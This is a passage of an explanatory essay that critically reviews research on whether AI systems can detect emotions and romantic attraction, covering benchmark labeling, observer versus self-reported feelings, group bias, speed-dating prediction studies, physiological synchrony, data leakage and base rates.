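*Chehre*, the 2026 test of video models, documents each step of its labeling. The researchers asked students at a North American university to act out 40 facial emojis on video, and 203 of them finished the task. The students also wrote what each emoji meant to them, and three researchers condensed these descriptions into at most six one-word labels per emoji.

The students made 11,055 recordings, and the team kept 2,400. It discarded recordings with incomplete expressions, hard-to-see facial movements or other faults, so the benchmark contains few of the half-formed expressions common in ordinary conversation. Software then copied the movements onto 42 synthetic faces to protect the students' privacy.

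Another 1,242 students, with an average age of 20, watched clips of the synthetic faces. For each clip, about 30 of them rated how well each label fitted, from 0 to 3, and picked the best two labels or "none". After the team dropped clips that looked jittery, 2,111 clips remained. The correct answer for each clip is the label with the highest average rating.

Nobody recorded a feeling at any point, and the *Chehre* team avoids the term "emotion recognition" for its own task.

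Scoring against a single correct answer also hides a lot of disagreement among annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.305 for their first choices. Suppose 12 of 30 annotators choose "surprised" and the other 18 split evenly between "amazed" and "excited". If "surprised" also has the highest average rating, a model that answers "amazed" is marked wrong, as 18 of the 30 annotators would be. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the top label on 43.5% of clips and GPT-5.6-Terra on 42.7%. Guessing at random among six labels and "none" would match about 14%.

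Researchers have practical reasons to use observers to label emotions. According to *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025), recruiting observers is easier than collecting self-reports, and several observers can label the same moment. They also judge from outward behaviour, as a model does. *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (2019) presents a Stanford dataset with both self-reports and observer ratings, and uses the observer ratings as its "gold standard" on the grounds that perceived emotion is arguably what a computer should aim for.

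Viewers' opinions are the proper ground truth for some purposes. For example, someone practising for a job interview may want to know how they come across.

### Models that agree with experts about imaginary people

A model can agree closely with observers even when there is no feeling to detect. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven models on 2,500 portraits made by image generators. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait from 0 to 7 on 40 emotions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

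κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts each mark anger on 20% of faces at random, they will agree on 68% of them: 4% that both mark and 64% that neither does. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The team used a version of κ that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 2 and 5 count nine times as heavily as ratings of 2 and 3.

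On the five emotions the experts agreed about most, including elation and anger, the average agreement (κ) between two experts was 0.468. The models' average agreement with an individual expert was 0.553, and every model did better than a second expert. Only one model beat the stricter standard of 0.563, which is the agreement between the average of three experts and the fourth. These results are impressive, but the portraits show people who don't exist, so there were no real feelings to check the ratings against.

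A low score can also mislead, because it may reflect how a model was asked to answer. The same models' average fell to 0.425 when researchers had them write their ratings as text instead of measuring the probability of a "yes" to one question per emotion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 when told to name exactly 25 emotions per face, and 0.432 when the instructions didn't include that quota. Specialised training may still matter for video, since *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) reports that general models trailed specialised ones on the DFEW video benchmark.

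Across all 40 emotions, the experts' average agreement was only 0.202. For "interest", the label that matters most to a dating app, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.08, meaning the experts agreed slightly less than would be expected by chance. A developer could hardly train a model to recognize interest from these labels.

### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Posed expressions tend to be intense and close to the textbook pattern, which makes them easier to classify. For *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (2020), Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues showed 124 people 162 clips from nine posed and five spontaneous databases, and ran the same clips through FACET, a commercial program. The viewers and the program each matched the databases' labels about 65% of the time. Both did better on posed clips, by 0.91 standard deviations for the viewers and 0.50 for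 the program.

In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested eight products on 937 clips, half of them posed. People matched the labels 72% of the time, while the products matched them 48% to 62% of the time. Most products did worse on spontaneous clips. The drop was much steeper in an earlier experiment they describe, where a forerunner of FACET correctly classified 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People's accuracy fell from 88% to 79%.

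Those products are now of historical interest, but their scores depended on how the clips were labelled. The spontaneous clips showed students watching film and television scenes chosen to move them, and the database's creators judged for themselves which emotion each clip showed. So even for spontaneous expressions, a "correct" answer meant agreeing with someone who had looked at the face. The creators labelled 196 of the 470 clips as happiness and three as anger, far too few to measure how well anything detects spontaneous anger.

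Newer models have a similar weakness. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) compared models' ratings of the intensity of speakers' emotions, based on video with sound, with average ratings by human observers. In one set of clips, actors spoke lines such as "Dogs are sitting by the door" with different emotions. The best model's ratings, from Qwen 3 Omni, had a correlation of 0.715 with the observers' ratings. Licht estimates that the correlation would be 0.831 without the noise in the observers' ratings, which is at least as good as the reliability of human raters.

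Gemini 3 Flash had the best correlation on speeches in the Canadian House of Commons, at 0.456, or about 0.5 after the same adjustment. Masking the background and cleaning up the sound did not consistently help. Even the result for actors is weaker than it looks, because Qwen's typical error was 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for a program that gave every clip the average rating.

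### Microsoft's withdrawal and what vendors claim now

Microsoft's product, one of eight that Dupré and colleagues tested, matched the labels on 53% of clips. On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it was removing classifiers of sensitive attributes. These covered emotion, gender and age, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’*. The classifiers became unavailable to new customers immediately and to existing customers within a year.

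Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions* reports that the company cited concerns about privacy and discrimination. Microsoft also said that there was no clear consensus on what emotions are and no way to establish a general link between expressions and emotions. The last two objections are about construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is said to measure, and a higher benchmark score would not resolve them.

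Microsoft did not give up on all emotion inference. In a statement reprinted in Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft’s Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*, it committed to assessing the validity of each system that claims to infer emotional states, from faces or anything else.

Some vendors now claim less in their technical documents than dating and wellness apps do in their marketing. Google, for example, is cautious in describing how Gemini responds to tone. Hume AI's commercial face model agreed with the experts about as well as a second expert did in Hallmen and colleagues' main comparison, but the company is fairly blunt about the limits of voice models. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, by its researchers Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), tested models from Google, OpenAI and others on 150 clips, and the best model named the labelled emotion 22.7% of the time. The models chose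 from 48 labels, many of them close in meaning, so guessing would have been right about 2% of the time.

The models did far better at comparing two clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the one that expressed a given emotion more strongly in 88.5% of 200 pairs, against 50% for guessing. An app might therefore do better to report that Daniel sounds more amused than he did five minutes ago, instead of naming his emotion. However, human annotators supplied the ground truth for both tasks, so this score also measures agreement with perceived emotion, and Ayllon and colleagues did not give human listeners the same test for comparison.

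A voice model may also get much of its answer from the words. *AHELM* (2025) included systems that turned speech into text and passed only the transcript to GPT-4o. On emotion detection, the best of these tied with GPT-4o Audio, which received the audio, though Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both. Ayllon and colleagues gave 15 voice assistants either a recording or its transcript and had people rate the replies. On nine naturalistic scenarios, ten assistants did worse with the recording than with the transcript, four did better and one did equally well. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better with the recording and five did worse.

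People still score well above some models on spoken tasks. In *EmoS* (2026), people averaged 84.8% over ten tasks, compared with 54.1% for GPT-4o-Audio, 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.4% for guessing. Newer models will probably match the answer keys of such benchmarks more often. Researchers would still have to compare the models' answers with speakers' self-reports to learn whether the models had become better at detecting feelings.

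### Biased models and biased labels

An average score can conceal larger errors for some groups than for others. Where those errors come from is harder to establish, because the labels may be biased as well:

model's rating − true value = (model's rating − label) + (label − true value)

A benchmark measures only how closely a model's output matches the annotators' labels. If annotators see women as more emotional than they are, a model that copies the annotators perfectly will have no measured bias.

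In Licht's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated emotional intensity in the actors' clips lower than human observers did, by 0.138 for men and 0.073 for women on a 0-to-1 scale. It therefore exaggerated women's intensity relative to men's by 0.066 (calculated before rounding). The gap was 0.080 for one version of Qwen 3 Omni and a negligible 0.002 for another. In the parliamentary speeches, four of five models exaggerated women's intensity relative to men's by 0.024 to 0.034, and the fifth erred by 0.039 in the opposite direction.

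Licht also reports standardised effect sizes as high as 8.6, but these compare averages from repeated resampling of the clips, and those averages vary very little. The gaps on the rating scale better show how much the bias matters.

The observers rated the actresses about 0.055 more intense than the actors, after Licht controlled for the emotion, the line and the intended intensity. If the women did act more intensely, the observers' labels were accurate and Gemini 2.5 Flash added a bias of 0.066. If the observers merely perceived women as more intense, the total bias is about 0.12. Determining which is correct would require an independent measure of the performances, such as coded muscle movements or loudness.

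Accuracy is easier to measure in speech transcription than in emotion recognition because people can check what a speaker said, whereas they can disagree about emotion labels. In Ayllon and colleagues' test, the ten most accurate transcription systems had word error rates of 4.4% to 7.0% for native speakers of English and 6.6% to 13.0% for speakers of second-language varieties, such as Indian, Nigerian and Filipino English. These errors will carry over into any emotion recognition system that relies on transcripts, and the transcripts will be less accurate when the speaker uses English as a second language.

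Licht could compare men and women because both datasets recorded the speaker's sex. Datasets like the ones in this section support few conclusions about other groups. Krumhuber and colleagues' 124 viewers all identified as white. The students in Dupré and colleagues' spontaneous clips were 18 to 25 and mostly white, and *Chehre*'s annotators were about 20 years old. An overall accuracy from such samples doesn't show how often the system will misread an older or Black user.

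The same is true for autistic people and people with facial differences. Someone with partial facial paralysis may be able to raise only one corner of the mouth, and a program trained on symmetrical smiles might mistake their smile for contempt. To find out how often this happens, developers would have to test their systems on people with facial paralysis and ask them what they felt.

Labels also depend on the labelers' culture. Trobriand Islanders saw a gasping face as threatening, while Americans saw it as afraid, so the two groups would have given a developer different training data. A model that matched the American labels perfectly would score 100% on an American benchmark but mislabel every gasping face by the islanders' standard.

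### Tests against people's own reports

The most direct evidence on felt emotion comes from El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on observers' labels for 237 hours of podcasts, then tested the models on other people's self-reports. The main test set, MuSE, contains 273 unscripted monologues, each about two minutes long. After each one, the speaker rated their own valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited).

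The team used the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises ratings that are consistently too high, too low or too spread out:

CCC = 2*r*·*s*₁·*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

*r* is the ordinary correlation, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages of the two sets of ratings, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table gives results for a voice model on activation and a transcript model on valence, because those inputs worked best for each.

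| MuSE monologues | Model and observers | Model and speaker | Observers and speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| Valence | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

(The first column compares short segments, and the other two compare whole monologues.)

A developer who tested the model only against observers' ratings would report a respectable 0.48 for activation, although the model had learned almost nothing about how excited the speakers felt. On valence, the model came about as close to the speakers' own ratings as human observers did, so the observers' labels are a large part of why its predictions differ from what the speakers reported.

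Self-reports are imperfect too, and they can depend on when people make them. El-Tawil and colleagues also used IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations in which speakers rated their own emotions after watching themselves on video. Speakers and observers agreed much more closely in this dataset, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence, and the team thinks the timing explains much of the difference. Someone watching a recording of themselves is partly an observer, so close agreement doesn't prove that the other observers detected the original feeling.

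Noisy self-reports also limit how well any detector can score. Even a perfect detector's correlation with the reports could be no higher than the square root of their reliability, or about 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5. Ordinary noise therefore can't account for a correlation as low as 0.03.

Readers of written messages also often disagree with the writers about what the writers felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotion labels that people and language models gave to text posts with the writers' own labels. Both agreed poorly with the writers, with kappas from 0 to 0.45, though the language models did better than the people on most emotions. In the customer-service messages of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), annotators usually missed admiration, fear and relief. In more than 70% of the cases in which the participant or an annotator reported one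 of these emotions, only the participant did.

### Context, personal information and body signals

Defenders of emotion recognition can reasonably reply that a face or voice alone is a poor test, and that systems will improve with more information. What people talk about does seem to affect the results. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score how much the content of each recording mattered to the speaker. On the monologues with the highest scores, the same model's estimates of valence (how positive or negative the speaker felt) had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.8 with the speakers' own ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On those with the lowest scores, agreement was close to zero.

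This is the best evidence here that software can predict felt emotion in new people and a new setting. It covers only valence (how positive or negative they felt), and the predictions rely mainly on their words. One model both picked out the significant monologues and rated their valence, so the result needs to be repeated with people judging which monologues are significant. The poorer results may be more relevant to a first date, where much of the talk is about jobs and travel.

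Visual context has a weaker record. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe the emotions of people doing craft work with a robot. They compared its descriptions with those of human observers using cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and is 1 for identical texts. Gemini averaged 0.860, compared with 0.771 for an older system that combined a face classifier with an object detector.

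The older system scored 0.771 with phrases like "neutral person, scissors, chair", which helps in interpreting the scale. When the researchers made Gemini choose a single emotion word, its lead over the face classifier (0.808 to 0.799) was no longer statistically significant. Most of Gemini's advantage came from describing the scene the way observers did.

In a second experiment, a delivery robot deliberately stopped too far from each of 40 participants, who then described their own feelings. Gemini's descriptions of those feelings had a similarity score of 0.693 when compared with the participants' own. The task was different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Hong and colleagues think the most likely reason for the drop is that Gemini had access only to what an observer could see. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred an apology adapted to their apparent mood. Gemini had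 not described those 31 participants' feelings significantly more accurately than the other nine's, so customer satisfaction is poor evidence that a system reads feelings correctly.

Information about the individual may also help. Müller, Huang and Bulling (2018), in *Detecting Low Rapport During Natural Interactions in Small Groups from Non-Verbal Behaviour*, filmed 78 people in 22 group discussions and asked them how much rapport they had felt with each of the others. Their model used a participant's facial behaviour to predict who had inspired the least rapport, with an average precision of 0.7, compared with 0.25 for chance. (Average precision is roughly the positive predictive value, averaged over different cutoffs.) When the model was also given the results of a personality questionnaire, it did as well using only the first third of the discussion.

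This shows that nonverbal cues can predict a self-reported feeling. But the model predicted the feelings of the others in the group, not of the person whose face it analysed. This also differs from personal calibration, which would involve learning one person's habits over months.

Training models on self-reports from one dataset has not reliably improved their performance on another. When El-Tawil and colleagues gave their models extra training on the self-reports in IEMOCAP, the best transcript model's CCC for valence on MuSE rose from 0.32 to 0.34. The voice model's CCC fell from 0.26 to 0.04, probably because IEMOCAP's speakers were acting.

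Signals from the body could in principle reveal something that observers can't see. In *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025), people watched acted emotional clips while a device tracked their eyes. Eye movements helped a model predict what the viewers felt, but it was better at predicting what they thought the actor was expressing. The model also received the emotion each actor meant to convey, which an app listening to Ruth and Daniel would not have.

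## How well attraction can be detected

Daniel laughs at Ruth's jokes, leans towards his screen and blushes. He may be attracted to her, or he may just like her, be polite, or be nervous because he hates video calls. Software meant to detect attraction has to tell these states apart, although they share many cues.

Attraction here means a romantic or sexual pull towards a particular person. It differs from liking, which need not be romantic or sexual, and from politeness, which need not involve any feeling. Arousal is bodily activation, such as a faster heartbeat, and it can come from coffee or stage fright. It can also increase attraction. Vargas Quiros and colleagues cite experiments in which exercise or a sudden fright led people to rate others as more attractive. The decision to meet again depends partly on attraction, but also on practical matters, such as whether one person is about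 to move abroad.

Questionnaires only partly separate these states. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) had speed daters rate three statements from 1 to 9: that they really liked the other person, that they were sexually attracted to them, and that they were likely to say yes to them. The answers agreed so closely that the team combined them into one score for romantic desire. Ruth can't use a model that predicts this score to distinguish between liking, sexual attraction and a likely yes.

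Attraction is also often one-sided. In the accelerometer study by Vargas Quiros and colleagues, the ratings that men and women gave each other were largely unrelated. The higher a man rated a woman as a sexual partner, the lower she tended to rate him as a romantic or sexual partner, though the link was weak.

### Popularity and chemistry

If Daniel rates Ruth 8 out of 9, he seems to be strongly interested in her. Psychologists split such a rating into parts, using what they call the social relations model:

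rating = overall average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect + error

The actor effect is how far Daniel's ratings of people in general are above or below average, which measures how choosy he is. The partner effect is how far the ratings Ruth receives are above or below average, which measures how popular she is. The relationship effect is Daniel's response to Ruth beyond what his choosiness and her popularity explain.

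Suppose Daniel rates Ruth 8 at an event where the average rating is 5. He gives 6 on average, so his actor effect is 1. She receives 6.5 on average, so her partner effect is 1.5. The predicted rating is therefore 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5. Only the remaining 0.5 could reflect anything special between Daniel and Ruth, and some of that may be error.

Joel and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from actor, partner and relationship effects. They studied 163 American undergraduates who went speed dating in 2005 and another 187 in 2007, each of whom had about twelve four-minute dates. Actor effects accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation, partner effects for 23% to 26%, and relationship effects for 31% to 36%. The rest was error. The particular pairing therefore mattered more than either person's general tendencies.

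This was also the part that the researchers could not predict. One to two weeks before the dates, the students had filled in a half-hour questionnaire about their personalities, values, attachment styles and ideal partners, which provided 182 measures in 2005 and 112 in 2007. The researchers analyzed these with random forests, which average the predictions of thousands of decision trees. This method can detect combinations that researchers have not specified in advance, for example that extraverted women appeal mainly to men who want an extravert.

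The forests predicted 4% to 18% of actor variance and 7% to 27% of partner variance, but no relationship variance. Most of the models for relationship variance had a negative score on the usual measure:

share of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the ratings)

The scores for relationship variance ranged from −4.6% to 1.3%. A score falls below zero when a model's predictions are worse than assigning every pair the same average.

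Joel and colleagues then trained models on the 2005 students and tested them on the 2007 students. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.19 for how much people desired others and 0.26 for how much others desired them. For the relationship effect, the correlation was −0.06 for men's desire and 0.02 for women's.

Popularity is easier to predict than the relationship effect because it belongs to one person, and averaging over a dozen dates smooths out the odd ones. People also know roughly how popular they are. Students who rated themselves as physically attractive got higher ratings from their dates. The relationship effect depends on how two people combine, and a model has only one short date per pair to learn from.

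To test whether random forests were capable of this task, Joel and colleagues generated artificial dates in which desire did depend on combinations of traits, and the forests found those combinations. When the researchers supplied what the real daters had reported right after each date, the forests explained 16% to 29% of relationship variance. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is close to another name for attraction, so the result shows that relationship effects are real, but not that an outsider could read them.

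A larger study might still do better. Joel and colleagues suggest that relationship effects may consist of many tiny influences, which would take thousands of participants to find. Nearly all their students were also about 19 or 20, and age or religion would probably help predict who likes whom in a more varied group.

This is strong evidence against matchmaking questionnaires. It doesn't rule out detecting attraction on a date, since Ruth's app would have access to Daniel's behaviour towards her, which no questionnaire contains. But a program could do fairly well at a speed-dating event just by learning that most men like Ruth, without analysing Daniel's behaviour. To show that the app detects his response to her, a developer would have to show that its predictions are more accurate than ones based only on his choosiness and her popularity.

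### What people can tell from watching

*Can third-party observers detect attraction in others based on subtle nonverbal cues?* reports three experiments in which a total of 346 adults and children watched silent clips of people on blind dates. A camera in the partner's glasses filmed the clips, so viewers saw each face up close. Half of the 32 people in the clips had said they wanted another date, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

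The adults did no better than guessing, whether a clip lasted three, six or nine seconds. Children did slightly worse than chance in one experiment. Inattention doesn't explain this, because the adults in the third experiment correctly identified 75% of basic emotional expressions in a separate test.

In the second experiment, viewers were right about 56% of the people who were interested and 44% of those who weren't. According to the study, interested people may have given clearer signals, or viewers may simply have leaned towards answering yes. A bias towards yes fits the figures very well, because someone who ignored the clips and said yes 56% of the time would score exactly 56% and 44%.

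Nine seconds of silent video gives viewers little information, although the interested daters did look coy for longer in those clips. Viewers who watch a whole date do better. Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, compared several kinds of judge on 964 of the four-minute dates from 2007 that Joel and colleagues had analysed. A date counted as a match if both people wanted to exchange contact details, which happened in 23% of pairs.

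| Judge | Material | Correlation with a match | Correlation with daters' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Transcript | 0.12 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Human readers | Transcript | 0.13 | 0.33 on average |
| Human viewers | Video | 0.31 | 0.46 on average |

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, was given only a transcript, so its result isn't evidence that software can read attraction from faces, voices or gestures. The result is useful as a comparison, because a company that sells nonverbal detection should be able to detect attraction better than anyone can from a transcript alone.

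Even the transcript result is weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variance, and GPT-4's correlation of 0.12 explains about 1.4% of the variance in matches. The number of words the pair exchanged correlated with matching at 0.13, so counting words would have predicted matches about as well as GPT-4 did.

GPT-4 also relied on some poor cues. Its predictions rose with the positive tone of the conversation (a correlation of 0.28), but tone was barely correlated with actual matches (0.05). Human judges made the same mistake. Talk about money was among the better signs that a date would not lead to a match, but neither GPT-4 nor the human judges gave it any weight.

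GPT-4's predictions, unlike the human readers', added a little to what the daters' own stated intentions revealed about matches, even though it had no training on these dates. When Matz and colleagues had it rate each date on 13 qualities, such as humour and flirtation, those ratings together explained about twice as much as its direct guess, but still only a few per cent. Current models are much more capable and many accept video, so we can't judge the best current software by GPT-4's score. Matz and colleagues propose testing such models against the people who watched the videos.

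The gap between readers and viewers suggests that sound and pictures carry information about attraction, but part of the gap has other causes. Matz and colleagues had at least 12 viewers rate every date but only four readers rate the transcripts, and averaging over more judges removes more noise. Viewers could also see how good-looking everyone was. Good looks make a match more likely but are not a sign of what the other person feels, so some of the 0.31 may reflect popularity rather than skill at reading cues.

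### The sound of flirting

A transcript leaves out how people speak. Ranganath, Jurafsky and McFarland (2009), in *It's Not You, it's Me*, trained software on both the words and the voices from 946 recorded speed dates between graduate students at an American university. After each four-minute date, the students rated from 1 to 10 how often they had flirted. The software was trained on these ratings, so it learned to detect self-reported flirting rather than attraction. People can flirt for fun without feeling attracted, and shy people may not flirt with someone they like.

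The software used pitch, loudness, speaking speed, laughter, turn-taking and word choice from both speakers. Men who said they were flirting spoke faster, more quietly and at a higher pitch. Women who said they were flirting laughed more and varied their pitch more. The software correctly classified 69.0% of the men and 71.5% of the women as flirting or not, compared with 50% for guessing. Their dates judged 62.2% of the men and 56.2% of the women correctly.

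That is a good result for its time, but the test was easier than detecting flirting on a real date. Ranganath and colleagues used only the top and bottom tenth of the flirting ratings, which left out everyone who had flirted a little. An app would also have to classify those people, who are the hardest cases. The study had only 200 examples for each sex, so chance alone could shift the percentages by about six points in either direction.

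Accuracy for men rose from 61.5% to 69.0% when the researchers added 30 features that a neural network had extracted from the pair's most common words. One of these features separated questions and stories from talk about school, research and Stanford. Software that treats academic talk as a sign that people aren't flirting may be right about graduate students, but it will be of little help with people outside universities.

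The paper also does not mention testing the software on speakers it had not been trained on, as Vargas Quiros and colleagues did for individual interest. The software could therefore have recognised the voice of a man who flirts on every date and repeated his label from the training data.

### Movement and the danger of a leaky test

Two analyses of the same speed dates show how much such choices can matter. In *Estimating attraction by quantifying bodily coordination using wearable sensors*, Kapcak (2019) computed 3,808 features of how each couple moved together, using data from accelerometers worn around their necks. With separate models for men and women, the AUC for one person's interest in the other was 0.75 to 0.80. For mutual interest, it was 0.78 to 0.82. The later paper, which Kapcak worked on with Vargas Quiros and others, used the same features, but the AUC was 0.51 to 0.61 for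 one person's interest and 0.50 to 0.56 for mutual interest.

The way Kapcak chose features is a likelier explanation for the fall than the way the later paper split its data. The thesis kept only features that had a statistically significant link with the ratings, and describes this as a step before training and testing. The later paper tested its models of individual interest on people whose dates were not in the training set, but this can't explain the fall for mutual interest, where neither study used different people for training and testing.

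At the usual threshold of 5%, about 190 of 3,808 useless features would pass by luck. If the test dates are among those used to select features, those lucky features will fit the test dates as well, and the model will appear to predict something. Researchers call this leakage. The later paper avoided the problem by reducing the number of features without looking at the ratings.

The remaining signal is weak. How much people moved overall was not significantly related to any of their ratings. Five of the 16 tests of individual interest did significantly better than chance. The best result was for women's interest in a man as a friend, with an AUC of 0.61, followed by men's romantic interest, at 0.60. For women's romantic interest the AUC was 0.52, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. A developer who cited this study to advertise a product that "detects romantic interest"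 would have evidence of slight accuracy in detecting men's interest and no evidence that it could detect women's.

More precise measures of movement may do better. *Body sway predicts romantic interest in speed dating* tracked speed daters' sway. People were more interested in a long-term relationship when one person's sway predicted the other's, but how similarly the two swayed made no difference. The link held after the researchers controlled for how physically attractive the daters found each other, which removes much of the effect of popularity and makes the study more relevant to chemistry than most. The researchers also played "groovy" music during some dates, and this increased people's interest in meeting again, so the interest a system tries to detect also depends on the setting.

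### Heartbeat and sweat

Some of the most widely reported results come from signals inside the body, such as heartbeat, which is harder to fake than a smile. *Physiological synchrony is associated with attraction in a blind date setting* (Prochazkova, Sjak-Shie and colleagues, 2021) describes blind dates held at Lowlands, a Dutch festival. On each date, two strangers sat at a table with a barrier between them. The barrier opened for three seconds for a first impression. Later it opened for two minutes to let them look at each other without speaking, and for two minutes of conversation. The researchers filmed the pair, tracked their gaze, and measured their heart rates and skin conductance.

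According to a Leiden University news item by Röst (2021), people were more attracted to partners whose heart rate and skin conductance rose and fell with their own, while smiles, gestures and looks did not predict attraction. If this holds generally, an app that has only a camera is measuring signals that don't predict attraction.

A finding of no effect in one study may not hold generally. Hoffmann and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on speed daters and found that sharing and receiving eye contact predicted whom the daters chose. Vargas Quiros and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that link eye contact, smiling, laughter and mimicry to self-reported attraction. A single study can fail to detect a link that appears across many studies, especially if the effect is small.

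The news item quotes the claim that internal signals "determine" attraction, but that claim is too strong. Attraction might synchronize two people's bodily signals, synchrony might make them feel attracted, or a lively conversation might cause both. ScienceAlert's *Romantic attraction is linked to synchronized heartbeats dating experiment reveals* notes that nobody knows which comes first. It also quotes the researchers' advice to repeat the experiment, ideally with more people and tighter controls, before anyone uses such measures in the field.

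*Bio-behavioral synchrony is a potential mechanism for mate selection in humans* found a similar link between synchrony in skin conductance and mutual interest in three separate groups of 15, 14 and 13 dates, which makes a fluke less likely. But the correlation of 0.51 is based on so few dates that synchrony might explain anywhere from 5% to 52% of the variation in mutual interest.

A more basic drawback for Ruth is that a single synchrony score describes the couple, so it is the same for her and Daniel. The study likewise measured mutual interest by adding the man's rating to the woman's. The total is 10 if both rate their interest as 5, but also if Ruth rates hers as 9 and Daniel rates his as 1. Ruth would be using the app to find out which of these is true.

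Two people can also synchronize for reasons unrelated to attraction, such as hearing the same glass break. Some people may synchronize with almost anyone and be popular because of it, in which case synchrony would partly measure popularity. Neither possibility makes the link between synchrony and attraction worthless, but a developer would have to rule out both before calling synchrony a sign of chemistry.

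Synchrony can be useful for tasks other than detecting attraction. The University of Cincinnati's classifier told four kinds of conversation apart with 75% accuracy, which fell to 65.6% without measures of synchrony. According to *Smash or pass?* (Dolan, 2024), the engineers tested the classifier on 16 pairs of friends, roommates, colleagues, partners and strangers, who held a positive conversation, a negative one, and two in which only one person talked.

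The 16 pairs had four conversations each, or 64 in total, so the improvement amounts to six conversations. The participants' own questionnaire answers correctly identified the type of conversation in 62 of the 64 (96.9%). The researchers assigned these types in advance and did not use attraction as a label. *Automated classification of conversation valence and arousal using autonomic nervous system responses*, a closely related study, also used types assigned in advance. Detecting that a conversation is pleasant and two-sided does not show whether either person wants a second date.

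### Brain signals

*Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that Dor Zazon and Nir Nissim recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 61 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel while each looked at 200 photographs of people of the sex they were attracted to. After each photograph, the students said whether they found the person attractive. The best models predicted these answers from the recordings with 71.3% accuracy.

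In a second stage, the students again saw the people they had liked, with feedback on whether those people liked them back. The researchers had invented the feedback and told the students so afterwards. Accuracy was higher, at 81.3%.

These results are encouraging for brain research, but they concern first reactions to a stranger's looks. Participants saw photographs, so their reactions could not reflect how the person behaved or responded to them. Much of what the models detected may be partner variance, meaning agreement about who is good-looking.

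The models were more accurate for picky students, and Hedrih reports a suggestion that this is because their brains respond more distinctly. That may be right, but a program that always answered "not attracted" would also be most accurate for picky students. To support this explanation, the models would have to beat that baseline for each of these students.

### Who took part in the tests

The most informative tests are those on new people, and the predictive studies differ a good deal on this point.

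| Study | Participants | Did the test use new people? |
|---|---|---|
| Joel and colleagues | 350 US undergraduates | Yes, in the test from 2005 to 2007 |
| Matz and colleagues | 187 of the same undergraduates | Yes, since GPT-4 had no training on them |
| Ranganath and colleagues | US graduate students | No mention of it |
| Kapcak | University recruits | No mention of it |
| Vargas Quiros and colleagues | 72 university recruits | Yes for one person's interest, no for mutual interest |
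| Cincinnati classifier (Dolan) | 16 pairs, most of whom knew each other | No mention of it |
| Brain-signal study (Hedrih) | 61 Israeli students | No mention of it |

The tests that clearly used new people produced the weakest results: no relationship variance explained, correlations of 0.12 to 0.23, and AUCs of about 0.5 to 0.6. These tests differ from the others in too many ways to prove that leakage inflated the higher scores, but their weaker results are a good reason to ask any vendor who quotes a high score whether the people in the test were new.

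Testing the methods on new people from the same university still covers only a narrow range of people. Participants in the speed-dating studies were mostly students in their late teens or twenties, and every date paired a man with a woman. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the methods would work for two women, for a 60-year-old widower, or in a country where it is respectable to avoid eye contact with strangers. The studies by Joel and colleagues and by Matz and colleagues also share a set of students, so they are not fully independent evidence.

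The studies also cover very short meetings. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* that few studies follow people as their interest in a possible partner rises and falls. They had 208 single people report on 1,065 potential partners over seven months. Even a perfect reading of Daniel's interest after four minutes could be out of date within days.

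### What one positive reading is worth

Speed daters come to meet someone, so a fair number of them will be interested in any given partner. The proportion is presumably much lower among colleagues, customers or people in a queue, many of whom will smile anyway. A positive reading would therefore be more likely to be wrong in those settings, even if the software works equally well everywhere.

This example again uses an imaginary detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, this time to detect one person's interest. The table shows the results it would give over 1,000 meetings.

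| People who are interested | Correct positive readings | False positive readings | Share of positive readings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 30% | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 10% | 70 | 270 | 21% |

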